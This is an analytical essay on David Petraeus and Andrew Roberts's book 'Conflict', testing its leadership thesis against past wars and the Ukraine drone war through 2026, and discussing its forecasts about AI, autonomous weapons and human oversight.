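# Petraeus and Roberts's Conflict on drones, artificial intelligence and future warfare

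## The book and its argument from past wars

*Conflict: The Evolution of Warfare from 1945 to Ukraine* (October 2023) is a history of war since the Second World War by David Petraeus and Andrew Roberts. Petraeus is a retired US Army general who commanded the American-led forces in Iraq and later in Afghanistan, and then ran the CIA. Roberts is a British historian and member of the House of Lords, known for his biographies of Napoleon and Churchill. The ECU Libraries catalogue lists ten chapters. The first eight run from the Chinese Civil War to the Iraq War, the ninth covers Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the tenth, on future wars, includes artificial intelligence (AI), drones and cyberattack. Petraeus and Roberts base their expectations of new weapons on a lesson they draw from the older wars, that leadership at the top decides wars more than equipment does.

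The invasion of Ukraine prompted the book. Petraeus recalls in *Strategic Lessons from Conflict*, an episode of the podcast No Way Out, that Roberts telephoned him soon afterwards and remarked that many books gave the geopolitical background but none gave the military history. Petraeus accepted because he wanted to write about the two wars he had commanded and to go back to Vietnam, the subject of his Princeton doctorate. Those wars became his chapters, three of the book's ten according to The Washington Times (2023). Michael Ard (2024), reviewing *Conflict* for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, calls Roberts the lead author. Petraeus tells much of Afghanistan and Iraq in the first person, and he is judging strategy that he carried out himself. John Nagl (2024), in a review for the US Army War College, calls the result the "closest thing to a memoir" of the general.

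*Conflict* covers only "conflicts that have contributed to the evolution of warfare", a phrase Tyler O'Neal quotes in his review for *InterAgency Journal*. The first edition came out ten days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and a British paperback with "to Gaza" in its subtitle followed on 26 September 2024. Schweitzer Online lists the paperback at 608 pages, compared with 544 in the hardback. Petraeus says the new edition adds the Gaza war and updates the material on Ukraine and the future of warfare, so the two editions differ in the chapters that deal with drones and AI.

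### The four tasks of strategic leadership

Petraeus uses "big ideas" to mean the overall strategic concept that a leader forms after grasping the whole situation. Getting them right is the first of the four tasks in the book's introduction for anyone leading a country or a military command. Goodreads' *Conflict Quotes* page quotes the passage. Petraeus explains each task at greater length, with examples from Iraq, in the Belfer Center's interviews, *David Petraeus on Strategic Command*.

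Leaders must first "grasp the overall strategic situation in a conflict" and craft a strategy to suit it. Before 2007, American troops in Baghdad often patrolled a neighbourhood and then drove back to a large base for the night. Petraeus's big idea was that soldiers could protect people only by living among them. Units moved into small stations in the city's districts. Petraeus says that residents who saw the soldiers were staying began to give them information about the insurgents, usually within a week or two.

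The second task is to communicate the strategy "throughout the breadth and depth of their organization and to all other stakeholders". When Petraeus took over in Iraq, he issued a letter to everyone under his command, rewrote the mission statement within days, and sent transcripts of his remarks at the daily briefing down to brigade commanders. The third task is to oversee the execution of the big ideas. For Petraeus this depends on how a commander spends the day, including which meetings he holds, which numbers he watches, and how often he goes on patrol to see whether a platoon has understood what he wants.

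Reviewers variously describe the fourth task as adapting, refining or changing the strategy. Petraeus and Roberts use the verbs "refined, adapted and augmented". In their account, leaders must work out what to change in the big ideas and then repeat the other three tasks. "Augmented" allows for new ideas as well as corrected ones, and Petraeus adds that a commander should abandon some old ones outright. In Conflict, a lesson counts as learned only when commanders have built it into the big ideas, communicated it and put it into effect.

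Petraeus and Roberts argue that exceptional strategic leadership is "the one absolute prerequisite for success" and that it is extremely rare. Petraeus ranks its first task, getting the strategy right, far above the rest because he thinks the others are worthless if the strategy is wrong.

### What changes in war and what does not

Petraeus and Roberts follow Carl von Clausewitz, the early nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, in separating the nature of war from its character. They hold that war is by nature violent, political and human in every age, while its character, meaning its weapons, methods and organisation, keeps changing. According to the University of Navarra's review *The conflict and the metamorphosis of the war phenomenon* (2024), specialists argued during the Iraq and Afghanistan years over whether this distinction still held or the nature of war had changed for good.

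*Conflict* treats technology as changing the character of war but not its nature. Petraeus and Roberts write that AI, new sensors and swarms of weapons amount to a "potentially revolutionary change in the character and conduct of war". A leader in a war of machines would still face the same four tasks as a guerrilla commander in 1945.

Petraeus and Roberts also discuss the nature of a particular war, such as whether it is an insurgency or an invasion. In The Hugh Hewitt Show's *General David Petraeus (USA, Ret.) On His New Book With Andrew Roberts* (2023), the radio host Hugh Hewitt read out a passage from the book in which Clausewitz writes that statesmen and commanders must before all else establish "the kind of war on which they are embarking". Petraeus and Roberts argue that William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam until 1968, failed to do this. He fought an insurgency with large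 units that hunted the enemy through the jungle, and he measured progress by counting bodies.

*Conflict* largely assumes, rather than shows, that the nature of war does not change. People gave the orders in every war in the eight historical chapters, so those wars could not have shown what happens when software takes over part of the work.

### Mao and Chiang

*Conflict* begins with the Chinese Civil War, which is the clearest example of its method. Roberts said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists started the war with all the major cities, four or five times as many men as Mao Zedong's Communists, and the advanced weapons of the surrendering Japanese. The Nationalists had lost the mainland by the end of 1949.

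Mao's big idea was an insurgency in three phases, as James Bradshaw summarises it in *How warfare has evolved*, his MercatorNet review of the Gaza edition. It would start with small guerrilla attacks, grow into larger ones from secure bases, and end as a conventional war to topple the government. Chiang needed to make his army the only one in China, but he scattered it across the country. He also failed at the second task, which extends to everyone with a stake in the outcome, because he alienated allies at home and abroad. Mao handled other factions more flexibly. Chiang failed at the third task because the warlords beneath him often refused to carry out even his better plans. Mao had no such trouble in the territory he held, where he consolidated control with great brutality. (Roberts does not treat leadership as a virtue. In Leadership and Legacy's *Learning from History with General David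 Petraeus and Andrew Roberts*, he points out that Hitler and Stalin had it too.) Mao had planned for the fourth task, revision, from the start, since each phase required his forces to fight in a new way.

Frank Dikötter, a historian of modern China, explains the same victory differently. In a Hoover Institution interview about his book *Red Dawn Over China*, he describes the Communists as a marginal, unpopular movement that Stalin armed heavily and that received Manchuria from the Soviet Red Army. If he is right, Soviet help closed much of the material gap on which the story's lesson depends. Petraeus and Roberts could answer that keeping Stalin's support was itself one of Mao's big ideas, but an explanation that broad would fit almost any victory.

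### Missiles in 1973, reform before 1991

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel with Soviet-made guided missiles that could destroy tanks and aircraft, the two arms Israel relied on most. Israel fared very badly in the opening days but recovered and won. Petraeus and Roberts credit the training and skill of Israeli soldiers, and they quote Michael Herzog, an Israeli general, as saying that even in an age of technology "man still stands at the center of the picture".

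This supports Petraeus and Roberts's view of weapons better than their view of leaders. Daniel Samet, in *The National Interest*'s "The Secrets of Warcraft", lists the hubris of Israel's military establishment in 1973 among the book's examples of poor command. Israel's leaders thus began with a wrong big idea, and the country survived largely because of the quality of the people below them. Ben Griffin, who heads the military history division at West Point, reviewed *Conflict* for *The Cipher Brief* and found the same tension throughout the book, which alternates between treating the strategist and the ordinary soldier as what matters most. He credits Petraeus and Roberts for not forcing an answer.

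Armies around the world developed new technology and tactics to deal with the missiles, and the results appeared in the Gulf War of 1991, according to the New York Journal of Books review of *Conflict*. In the United States, this work included a large training centre in the Californian desert and a new doctrine (a military's agreed written account of how its forces should fight), which the Army issued in 1982 as AirLand Battle. Petraeus saw the later part of this work up close as aide to the Army's chief of staff, Carl Vuono. In the Belfer Center interviews, he describes how Vuono worked through what each lesson of an operation such as the 1989 invasion of Panama meant for equipment and six other areas: doctrine, organisation, training, the education of leaders, personnel policy and facilities.

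The most useful lesson from the older wars for anyone thinking about drones is that a cheap weapon surprised a strong army, and the full response took most of two decades and had more to do with institutions than with a counter-weapon. The coalition's victory over Iraq in 1991 is weaker evidence for reform than it looks, because the coalition was so much richer and better equipped that it would probably have won with less reform. Petraeus also gives President George H. W. Bush some credit for the big idea that Iraq's seizure of Kuwait "will not stand", which Bush announced to generals still wary after Vietnam.

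Petraeus and Roberts reject the lesson many drew from the Gulf War in the 1990s, that sensors and precision weapons had brought about a "revolution in military affairs" and would let small forces do the work of large ones. The Iraq chapter describes high-tech "shock and awe" as "not a substitute for troop numbers". Petraeus also regrets that Washington made the Afghan forces use American equipment too sophisticated for them to run without foreign contractors. On No Way Out he put the number of contractors at 17,000 and said that once they left, Afghan commandos could no longer fly to the aid of besieged garrisons. Bradshaw is unconvinced that simpler machines would have helped, since the same army struggled to buy and use donkeys because people kept stealing the money.

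### Hindsight and the choice of wars

Petraeus was using the four tasks long before he wrote the case studies. *Petraeus Outlines Basic Leadership Tenets* (Miles, 2009) reports that he gave nearly the same list at Harvard fourteen years before the book. He has said on Leadership and Legacy that the main lesson from writing the chapters was the importance of getting the big ideas right, and that he and Roberts then went back to stress it in the introduction. He has also called the tasks the prism through which they examined each war. Both accounts may be accurate, but writers who examine every war through four tasks will tend to find that the winners performed them, unless they define a right idea independently of who won. The first task calls for an "appropriate" strategy, a term that does not supply such a definition.

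Judgements about who won a war can also change. Petraeus told Hewitt that after Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, his staff at US Central Command reassessed the fighting and found that Israel had done much more damage than they had realised. The CIA reassessed it again under his leadership. Any judgement of Israel's big ideas based on the war's result would have had to change too.

Two reviewers object that Petraeus and Roberts leave out the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. The New York Journal of Books reviewer wanted it included because Hezbollah, though not a state, fought with missiles and military organisation like those of a state. The University of Navarra reviewer says the war discredited effects-based operations, a fashionable American theory in which planners choose strikes for their effect on the enemy's behaviour and not simply for what they destroy. He suspects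 that British or American involvement influenced which wars the book covers, and doubts that Korea or the Falklands changed warfare much. The omission particularly weakens the book's argument about technology, because few wars since 1945 have set such an advanced air force against such a well-armed militia.

Petraeus commanded in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in both wars he applied his model of counterinsurgency, which was to secure the population, hold the ground and build up local forces. Violence in Iraq fell sharply after 2007, but the prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, then undid the progress with the Sunni tribes, which made it easier for Islamic State to gain ground. The Afghan state collapsed in 2021. Ard asks whether these failures exposed "inherent flaws in modern counterinsurgency strategy". He adds that any theory looks better when more troops are sent to carry it out, so it is hard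 to say how much of the improvement in Iraq came from the strategy and how much from the reinforcements.

Petraeus argues that nobody gave the idea a fair trial in Afghanistan. He told Hewitt that it took until late 2010 to get the strategy, troop numbers and organisation right together, and that they stayed right for about seven months before the drawdown began. He may be correct, but every failed campaign falls short somewhere, so this defence is always available. Malaya in the 1950s, Petraeus and Roberts's favourite success, points to a limit that better generalship would not have removed. Roberts says in Audible's *In the Room with Peter Bergen* transcript that the British commander there, Gerald Templer, won people over by offering them independence. Britain could make that offer because it governed Malaya, but in Baghdad and Kabul the concessions that mattered were up to Maliki and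 the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai.

The Vietnam chapter is the book's best reply to the charge of hindsight because it judges ideas separately from who won, which is necessary if right ideas are to explain victory. Petraeus and Roberts blame American leaders for getting the big ideas wrong for years, yet O'Neal reports their conclusion that success was unlikely even if those leaders had performed all four tasks perfectly. The Vietcong were too determined, the terrain too difficult, the sanctuaries across the border too safe, and Soviet and Chinese help too steady. Petraeus and Roberts also find sound ideas on the losing side. Small teams of US Marines who lived in the villages had the right approach, and a better strategy for the whole war emerged after 1968, but too late.

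O'Neal complains that Petraeus drops this reasoning for Afghanistan, where Petraeus thinks an affordable, lasting commitment might still have been possible at the end. The Taliban were as determined as the Vietcong, had as good a refuge in Pakistan, and fought in mountains as difficult as Vietnam's terrain. Iran also interfered from the other side of Afghanistan. Petraeus answers that America entered Afghanistan out of necessity after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and fought there with volunteers instead of conscripts. Those differences affect how long the American public would tolerate the war, but have little to do with whether any strategy could have beaten the Taliban while Pakistan sheltered them. Petraeus himself told Hewitt that the sanctuaries were the campaign's Achilles' heel.

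## What the book concludes from the war in Ukraine

Petraeus and Roberts finished their chapter on Ukraine in 2023, the war's second year, and did not try to predict how the war would end. Griffin finds it the most compelling chapter for their thesis because Presidents Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin contrast so sharply as leaders. Later events have tested it more than any other chapter. The small attack drones that caused most Russian casualties in 2026 had only begun to matter when the book went to press.

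### The advance on Kyiv and the two presidents

Russia's leaders expected to take Kyiv within days of invading in February 2022, install a friendly government and withdraw. Petraeus and Roberts blame the plan before anything else. *General David Petraeus on the Russia-Ukraine War* (Davidson and Cunningham, 2023) quotes their criticism that Putin and his generals attacked on "no fewer than seven different axes" when they should have concentrated on the capital. Russia also lacked unity of command, with no single commander authorised to coordinate the battles, direct supplies and commit reserves. Armoured columns stretched for miles and ran short of fuel, ammunition and rations. The New York Journal of Books reviewer recounts that Ukrainian artillery shelled the columns while soldiers attacked them with anti-tank missiles.

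Petraeus and Roberts see an old pattern in this. They list six wars that Russia fought beyond Russian-speaking lands between 1904 and 1989, and argue that all six went badly for much the same reasons: "poor logistics, badly integrated arms, low morale and so on". The list is selective, because they leave out the war against Hitler as a defence of the motherland, although the Red Army spent the last year of that war advancing through Poland and Germany.

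On The Hugh Hewitt Show in October 2023, Petraeus assessed Zelensky on the four tasks of strategic leadership. Zelensky's big idea was to stay in Kyiv, defend it and keep the country's men at home to fight. He communicated it in nightly addresses and in speeches to foreign parliaments, each written for its audience. He oversaw the campaign by visiting the front and firing people who performed poorly. Petraeus also credited him with the fourth task, refining his ideas "again, and again and again", but gave no example.

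The book gives a second explanation for Russia's failure, which is in tension with the first. Petraeus and Roberts write that Putin had not noticed that the advantage in war "had shifted decisively from the offense to the defense". If they are right about that shift, a well-led Russian army would also have struggled, and Ukraine's survival owes less to Zelensky's leadership than the contrast between the presidents suggests. Russia had a bad plan and faced a strong defence at the same time, so the retreat from Kyiv does not show how much each cause mattered.

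The leadership argument has had mixed support since then. Bergen's *Who is winning?* (2024) reports that by February 2024 Petraeus thought the tide had shifted and Russia had some momentum. Russia took roughly 4,100 square kilometres that year, according to the US Army War College's *Innovation and Adaptation*. But the faults that Petraeus and Roberts found in Russian command have lasted. In *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, Jimmy Rushton (2026) of the Kyiv Independent reports that October 2026 was Russia's worst month of the war for casualties. Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps told him that Russian commanders receive deadlines for taking ground and cannot call off a failing attack. The corps is fighting those commanders and has reason to disparage them, but its account fits the losses.

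Petraeus and Roberts call exceptional leadership a prerequisite for success. That claim allows for exceptional leaders who lose, so Zelensky's failure to win does not refute it. Russia's slow gains under Putin are harder for them to explain, unless gains made with such heavy losses do not count as success.

### How much the weapons decided

Petraeus and Roberts write that the war in Ukraine "may well be history's first full-scale drone war". Their main example is the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone armed with guided missiles and flown by a crew on the ground. Ukraine had only a few, but Petraeus and Roberts credit them with denying Russia control of the skies and making its forces move more cautiously. They do not think drones saved Ukraine, however. Ard reports their view that superior training and morale held off defeat. NATO countries had trained the Ukrainian army for eight years after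 Russia seized Crimea, and its soldiers were defending their own homes.

The TB2 was a poor guide to how drones would be used later in the war. By the middle of 2023 it had almost vanished from the front because Russian air defences kept shooting it down, according to *The Bayraktar era*, a history on a personal website and so a weak source. The first-person-view (FPV) drone replaced it. This is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using its camera. A Ukrainian drone commander says in Foreign Affairs' *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025) that FPV drones began to change the war in summer 2023, a few months before *Conflict* came out.

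Alec Russell, foreign editor of the Financial Times, reports in his review *What can Ukraine teach us about the future of war?* (2023) that Petraeus and Roberts thought accurate, drone-guided artillery had made manoeuvre "extremely difficult". They were describing drones that find targets for guns to destroy, but three years later the drone usually does both. They were right that attackers would struggle to move, though artillery turned out to be a smaller part of the reason than they expected. They also stressed that electronic warfare, the jamming or faking of radio and navigation signals, can defeat precision weapons, and this has remained important.

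In 2023, Petraeus told the Renew Democracy Initiative, in *You actually can feel this battlefield*, that the war in Ukraine offered only glimpses of future warfare. He thought the fighting looked like what would have happened if the Cold War had turned hot in the late 1980s, because most of the weapons dated from that period. Smartphones, internet access, social media and open-source intelligence, which is information gathered from public material, seemed new to him. A person with a phone could give either army a report good enough to act on.

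He has since changed his mind. He told Audrey MacAlpine that "This is the future of war" in *"Software-Defined Warfare" Has Arrived*, an interview he gave in Kyiv after Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025. He pointed to remotely driven vehicles that carry supplies forward and bring casualties back, and to an offensive that Ukraine carried out entirely with remotely operated machines.

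### Six domains in one war

Petraeus and Roberts count six domains of war: land, sea, air, cyber, space and information. At sea, Ukraine had almost no navy and had to improvise. Townhall's *David Petraeus* (2023) highlights the book's account of private donors who paid for drones to attack Russian ships in the Black Sea. Two years later, Petraeus told MacAlpine that Ukraine had sunk a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and confined the rest to a port far to the east. Drones do not deserve all the credit, since missiles sank the flagship, the *Moskva*, in April 2022.

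The book's advice on air power has held up less well. Ard notes that Petraeus and Roberts urge Western governments not to skimp on air power and have no doubts about the F-35, the West's most advanced fighter. Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that the sky over Ukraine has split into layers. An air force can control the layer where jets fly and still leave its own troops exposed to thousands of drones a few hundred metres up. If so, fighters would still be worth having, but even the best ones would no longer protect an army on the ground.

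Space matters in Ukraine mainly because of satellite internet. Starlink, run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, gave Ukrainian soldiers broadband in remote parts of the front. They used it for Delta, software that combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and individual soldiers on a shared map. Petraeus and Roberts warn that the influence of tycoons such as Musk will have to be taken into account in future wars. Russia later came to depend on Starlink as well, using it to steer long-range drones by live video, until Ukraine managed to restrict its access in February 2026.

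Cyberattacks have done less than many Western officials and analysts predicted before the invasion. Adriaan van Staden, reviewing the book for the Australian Army, says that Petraeus and Roberts treat cyber as a critical domain and find it most effective when combined with propaganda, as in Crimea in 2014. As the 2022 invasion began, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the satellite network of Viasat, an American company whose service Ukraine's forces used. In December 2023, two months after the book came out, hackers cut off service for several days at Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers. Both attacks did serious damage, but neither stopped the Ukrainian army from fighting, and Russian missiles have hurt the country far more.

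Petraeus and Roberts call Ukraine the first "open-source war". Ukrainians report Russian positions through a chatbot on their phones, and both armies use social media to sap each other's morale. Petraeus and Roberts praise Zelensky for speaking bluntly and avoiding spin. They advise countering disinformation by being "first with the truth", a rule American forces tried to follow in Iraq.

They also cite an MIT study that shows how hard that is. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, traced about 126,000 stories that some three million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, relying on six fact-checking organisations to sort true from false. Users were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The pattern remained after the researchers removed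 automated accounts.

The study is a limited guide to war. Fact-checkers choose which stories to check, so the main sample does not represent ordinary news. A retweet does not show that anyone believed the story, let alone that it changed what a soldier or voter did. In 2021, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data by comparing true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, and most of the differences in how the stories branched from user to user disappeared. False stories still reached more people, but probably just because each reader was more inclined to pass them on. The study gives governments a reason to publish quickly, but it does not show whether doing so helped Ukraine.

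### Casualties and production by late 2026

In *Episode 128*, a podcast from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London dated 9 September 2026, Petraeus attributes nearly nine in ten Russian casualties at the front to unmanned systems. Official Ukrainian figures for the same month give a lower share, in which drones accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers counted as killed or badly wounded (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). Petraeus was speaking only of the front line, which may explain part of the gap.

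These casualty figures differ from the share of strikes that drones carry out, though people often confuse the two. The measures need not match, because a strike may miss or destroy an empty vehicle. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimates the share of strikes for both armies. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, gives another estimate for casualties.

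| Date | Source | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Defense Priorities | Casualties in the war from FPV drones | Up to 80% |
| April 2026 | Zagorodnyuk | Russian casualties from Ukrainian drone units | Over 80% |
| September 2026 | RUSI (Petraeus) | Russian killed and wounded at the front from unmanned systems | Nearly 90% |
| September 2026 | Rushton, from Ukrainian official data | All Russian killed and badly wounded, from drones | About 70% |
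| 2026 | CSIS | Strike missions by drones, both armies | Roughly 80% |

There is little independent evidence of drones' share of casualties. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that Delta holds a video of every drone hit and that Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation cluster, verifies it. Units earn points for verified hits, which they can exchange for more equipment. The official count probably overstates drones' share, because drone crews have both a camera and a reason to report hits, while mines and artillery shells leave less proof. A drone crew may also claim a man whom a shell had already wounded. Outsiders' impressions still suggest a very high share. Walter Russell Mead, in *Ukraine Offers a Glimpse at the Future of War*, describes meeting medics in 2026 who no longer treat bullet wounds. Kavanagh accepts a figure of up to 80%, even though she rejects Petraeus's advice on how Ukraine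 should fight.

The reported number of Russian soldiers hit by Ukraine's drone forces was still rising in late 2026. The Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate military branch for drones, reported hitting 13,468 in September, 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Bad weather can reduce the daily count. Taisiia Vivdych reports in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (2026) that it fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November, when Russia attacked under fog.

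Production has grown just as fast. Zagorodnyuk says Ukraine reportedly made and deployed four million drones in 2025, and in September 2026 Petraeus put output at around eight million a year. In CBS News' *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn "whole new concept ..." from Ukraine*, he recalled one manufacturer telling him it would make three million in 2026, ten times what the whole United States produced the year before. At eight million a year, Ukraine would have made more than twenty drones for each of the 302,000 Russian casualties it attributed to drones between January and late October. The ratio is crude because many drones scout, carry supplies or attack vehicles, but it suggests that armies now expend drones like ammunition.

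Petraeus says that Ukrainian teams update software every week and hardware every few weeks. Zagorodnyuk describes much the same pace. He says units manage it because the soldiers who fly the drones also modify them, in workshops with their own stocks of parts, and successful changes spread through personal contacts and messaging apps.

One of the book's firmer claims is that in long wars the side that "learns and adapts the fastest often prevails". Ukraine has usually been quicker than Russia to use commercial technology, but the Center for a New American Security found that Russia then copied what worked. When both armies learn this fast, an advantage may last only weeks, and neither has yet learned quickly enough to win.

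### Tanks and combined arms

Combined arms means using infantry, armour, artillery, engineers and air power together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Petraeus and Roberts list Russia's failure to integrate these arms well among the causes of its failure in 2022. The Marine Corps University article *The Big Three Revisited* also blames poor tactics and bad planning for the heavy losses, so on this reading Russia lost tanks on the road to Kyiv because its army misused them.

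Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023 was a harder case, because Ukraine had Western training and equipment and still gained very little ground. Petraeus said that November, in remarks that Davidson and Cunningham quote, that American doctrine requires air superiority to break through defences like Russia's, and that Ukraine did not "even have air parity". Western governments had also been slow to approve tanks and aircraft. He similarly argues that counterinsurgency never got a fair trial in Afghanistan. The argument is more convincing for Ukraine because combined arms, by definition, includes air power.

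Since then armoured vehicles have largely disappeared from attacks. *Innovation and Adaptation* reports that Russia lost more than 5,000 tanks and infantry vehicles in 2024. By September 2026 drones threatened anything that moved within 20 kilometres of the front, and a Ukrainian military spokesman said Russia had mostly stopped using heavy equipment in assaults. Its infantry now advances slowly in groups of a few soldiers. Petraeus agrees that traditional armoured manoeuvre has effectively stopped.

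Zagorodnyuk doubts that an army with real command of the air would do better, because jets cannot clear small drones from low altitudes. Nobody has tested this in Ukraine, where neither side has had such command. He also cites Iran's drone attacks on American forces and their allies in 2026, which got through some of the world's best air defences. Those were long-range attacks, mainly on bases and infrastructure, so they are weak evidence about whether tanks with full air support could break through a defended line.

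Zagorodnyuk considers the changes in Ukraine a revolution in military affairs, a label that Petraeus and Roberts reject for the 1990s. His revolution depends on enormous numbers of precise weapons rather than small, high-tech forces, so the two positions are closer than they sound. A writer in War on the Rocks is more skeptical and compares drones to the machine guns, artillery and tanks of the First World War, which killed huge numbers of people but at first were not decisive. The comparison still gives some support to combined arms, since armies broke the deadlock in 1918 partly by learning to use the new weapons together.

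People remain central to the fighting, much as Petraeus and Roberts would expect. CSIS estimates that an FPV drone strike takes three to six people, including the pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. Ben Hodges, a retired American general, worries in CSIS's *Conflict in Focus* that talk of drones distracts armies from training and leading their soldiers well. Can Kasapoglu argues in *Ukraine's Drone War* that unmanned systems do not replace soldiers, although they let Ukraine hold off a larger army with fewer soldiers.

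The book's case for combined arms therefore still explains Russia's failure in 2022, but it does not justify expecting armoured breakthroughs. Petraeus and Roberts partly recognised this. Russell reports that they believed NATO would consider a "hedgehog" defence, designed to inflict the heaviest possible losses on an advancing attacker, because manoeuvre had become so difficult. The principle that each arm should cover another's weaknesses still applies, but in a form they did not describe. Ukrainian crews send out scout drones, bombers and one-way attack drones together, and on foggy days they still need infantry and artillery to hold the line.

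## What the book forecasts about AI and autonomous weapons

The final chapter of *Conflict* looks ahead to weapons that might not need a pilot, unlike almost every drone in the book's account of Ukraine. Judging by page references in van Staden's and O'Neal's reviews, artificial intelligence takes up about eight of the chapter's 38 pages, which also cover hybrid warfare, deepfakes and monopolies over strategic minerals. The forecast is brief, and much of the reasoning behind it comes from Petraeus's interviews.

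### The forecast and whose words it uses

In its central passage, *Conflict* forecasts a "potentially revolutionary change" in the character of war from combining AI with new sensors, faster command, long-range hypersonic missiles, swarms of "killing machines" and directed-energy weapons, which disable targets with lasers or microwaves. Together these would bring "command speeds hitherto unimaginable" and force armies to find new ways to defend themselves.

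The passage's wording may not be Petraeus and Roberts's own. Goodreads lists it among quotations from *Conflict*, but also lists lines by Bismarck and Herzog there. The website Non.copyriot reproduces part of an earlier report by John Allen, a retired US Marine general, who urged NATO to invest in AI. His list of technologies begins almost identically to the one in the passage, with artificial intelligence, deep learning and computer vision. Allen calls war at machine speed "hyperwar". *Hyperwar*, a chapter he wrote with Ben Hodges and Julian Lindley-French, warns that Europe could face a "digital Dreadnought moment", after the British battleship of 1906 that made its rivals obsolete. The resemblance suggests borrowing but does not prove it. It is safest to call the passage a forecast that Petraeus and Roberts endorse. Van Staden confirms that they see military AI as inevitable and transformative.

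Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. *Ghost in the Machine* (Ferguson 2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, collects several. The American general Robert Cone suggested in 2014 that robots could replace a quarter of US troops by 2030. In 2017 John Bassett, a British intelligence analyst, predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. Ukraine did make far more drones in 2025 than it had soldiers, but people flew the drones, which did not replace the soldiers.

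Directed-energy weapons have been the slowest part of the forecast to arrive. A US Army platoon took laser-armed vehicles to Iraq in 2024, and European Security & Defence's *Ground Based DEWs* (2025) reports that the results fell below expectations. The Army postponed plans to make the laser a regular procurement programme and ordered new prototypes. After testing prototypes against a drone swarm at Fort Sill in June 2025, it stressed that short-range lasers would supplement rather than replace guns and missiles.

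### How speed pushes people aside

The argument for autonomy starts from reaction time. Software can spot an incoming weapon and choose a response in a fraction of a second. If a person must approve that response, the person becomes the slowest part of the system. An enemy whose machines act without approval will then tend to win, so each side has a reason to delegate more decisions to machines, even if both would prefer that neither delegated any.

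Petraeus made this argument on Audible's podcast with Peter Bergen in 2023, before the book came out. When machines fight machines, he said, "the slowest machine loses". He still spoke of a human in the loop, but he meant the person who designs the algorithm and sets the conditions under which the machine may act. This stretches the term, which normally means someone who approves each attack. When the weapon fires, Petraeus's designer may not be doing that, or even be on the loop, which means watching and able to intervene.

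*Conflict* sounds more worried. Van Staden reports that Petraeus and Roberts warn of catastrophic miscalculation when autonomous systems operate without human oversight, and of the moral compromises involved in using them. They also expect countries to put AI dominance ahead of ethical constraints. If they are right, a warning alone will not restrain anyone. Yet the signed reviews report no rule for which attacks need a person's approval, how much time a supervisor needs to step in, or who is responsible for a mistake. Petraeus's 2023 comments partly fill this gap, but they weaken the oversight the book calls for and do not show what Roberts thinks.

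People who study military AI have long worried about escalation. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a possible "singularity" in warfare, when battle moves too fast for people to keep up. Ferguson quotes him as saying that wide use of military AI could make it harder to control escalation and to end a war.

Petraeus agreed with Bergen that swarms of stealthy, AI-guided drones were a dystopian prospect, but said the United States should make them as frightening as possible so that nobody would risk a war. This reflects the book's recurring theme that "money spent on deterrence is seldom wasted". But fast weapons can also undermine deterrence. DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft* argues that hypersonic weapons leave governments almost no time to deliberate or consult allies, which pushes them towards automated or pre-emptive responses. It compares this with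 Cold War fears that a policy of "launch on warning" could turn a false alarm into a nuclear war. A government that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of a war has a reason to strike first, however frightening the other side's arsenal is.

The argument that weapons need autonomy to act quickly is strong for shooting down a missile, where a delay of seconds means failure, but weak for attacking a bridge or an office building, which will still be there in an hour. An army could let machines fire at other machines and still require a person to approve every attack on a building, without losing much.

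### From the pilot's radio to onboard software

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed armies towards autonomy more than the need for speed has. The pilot of a small attack drone usually depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the aircraft and the other returning its video. A jammer near the target drowns out both with noise. The link is often weakest during the attack, because the drone drops low and hills or buildings come between it and the pilot.

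Fibre-optic cable partly solves the problem of jamming. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass thread that carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. But the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, the weight of the spool reduces the explosives it can carry, and the thread can snag or break. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at RUSI, also says in The Telegraph's *The race is on to build the next superweapon* (2025) that high-power microwaves would destroy a drone's circuits with or without a cable.

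Onboard software removes the need for a constant link to the pilot. In its simplest form, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if the signal is lost. More advanced software can navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images. Neither makes the drone an autonomous weapon, since a person still chooses the target. A drone becomes one when it searches an area and selects its own targets. Software that can follow a tank needs fairly little further engineering to find one, so armies could begin using autonomous weapons without clearly deciding to.

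Petraeus has described this shift repeatedly since the book came out. Ukrainian World Congress' *General Petraeus* (2024) reports him saying that unmanned systems in Ukraine were starting to fight each other, and that algorithms would eventually replace remote pilots. People would define the task and the conditions, and the machine would carry it out. He said some air and missile defences already work this way, because "hitting a bullet with a bullet" happens too fast for a person. By 2026 he had turned to how armies should organise command around autonomous machines. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* summarises his essay on the subject with Isaac Flanagan.

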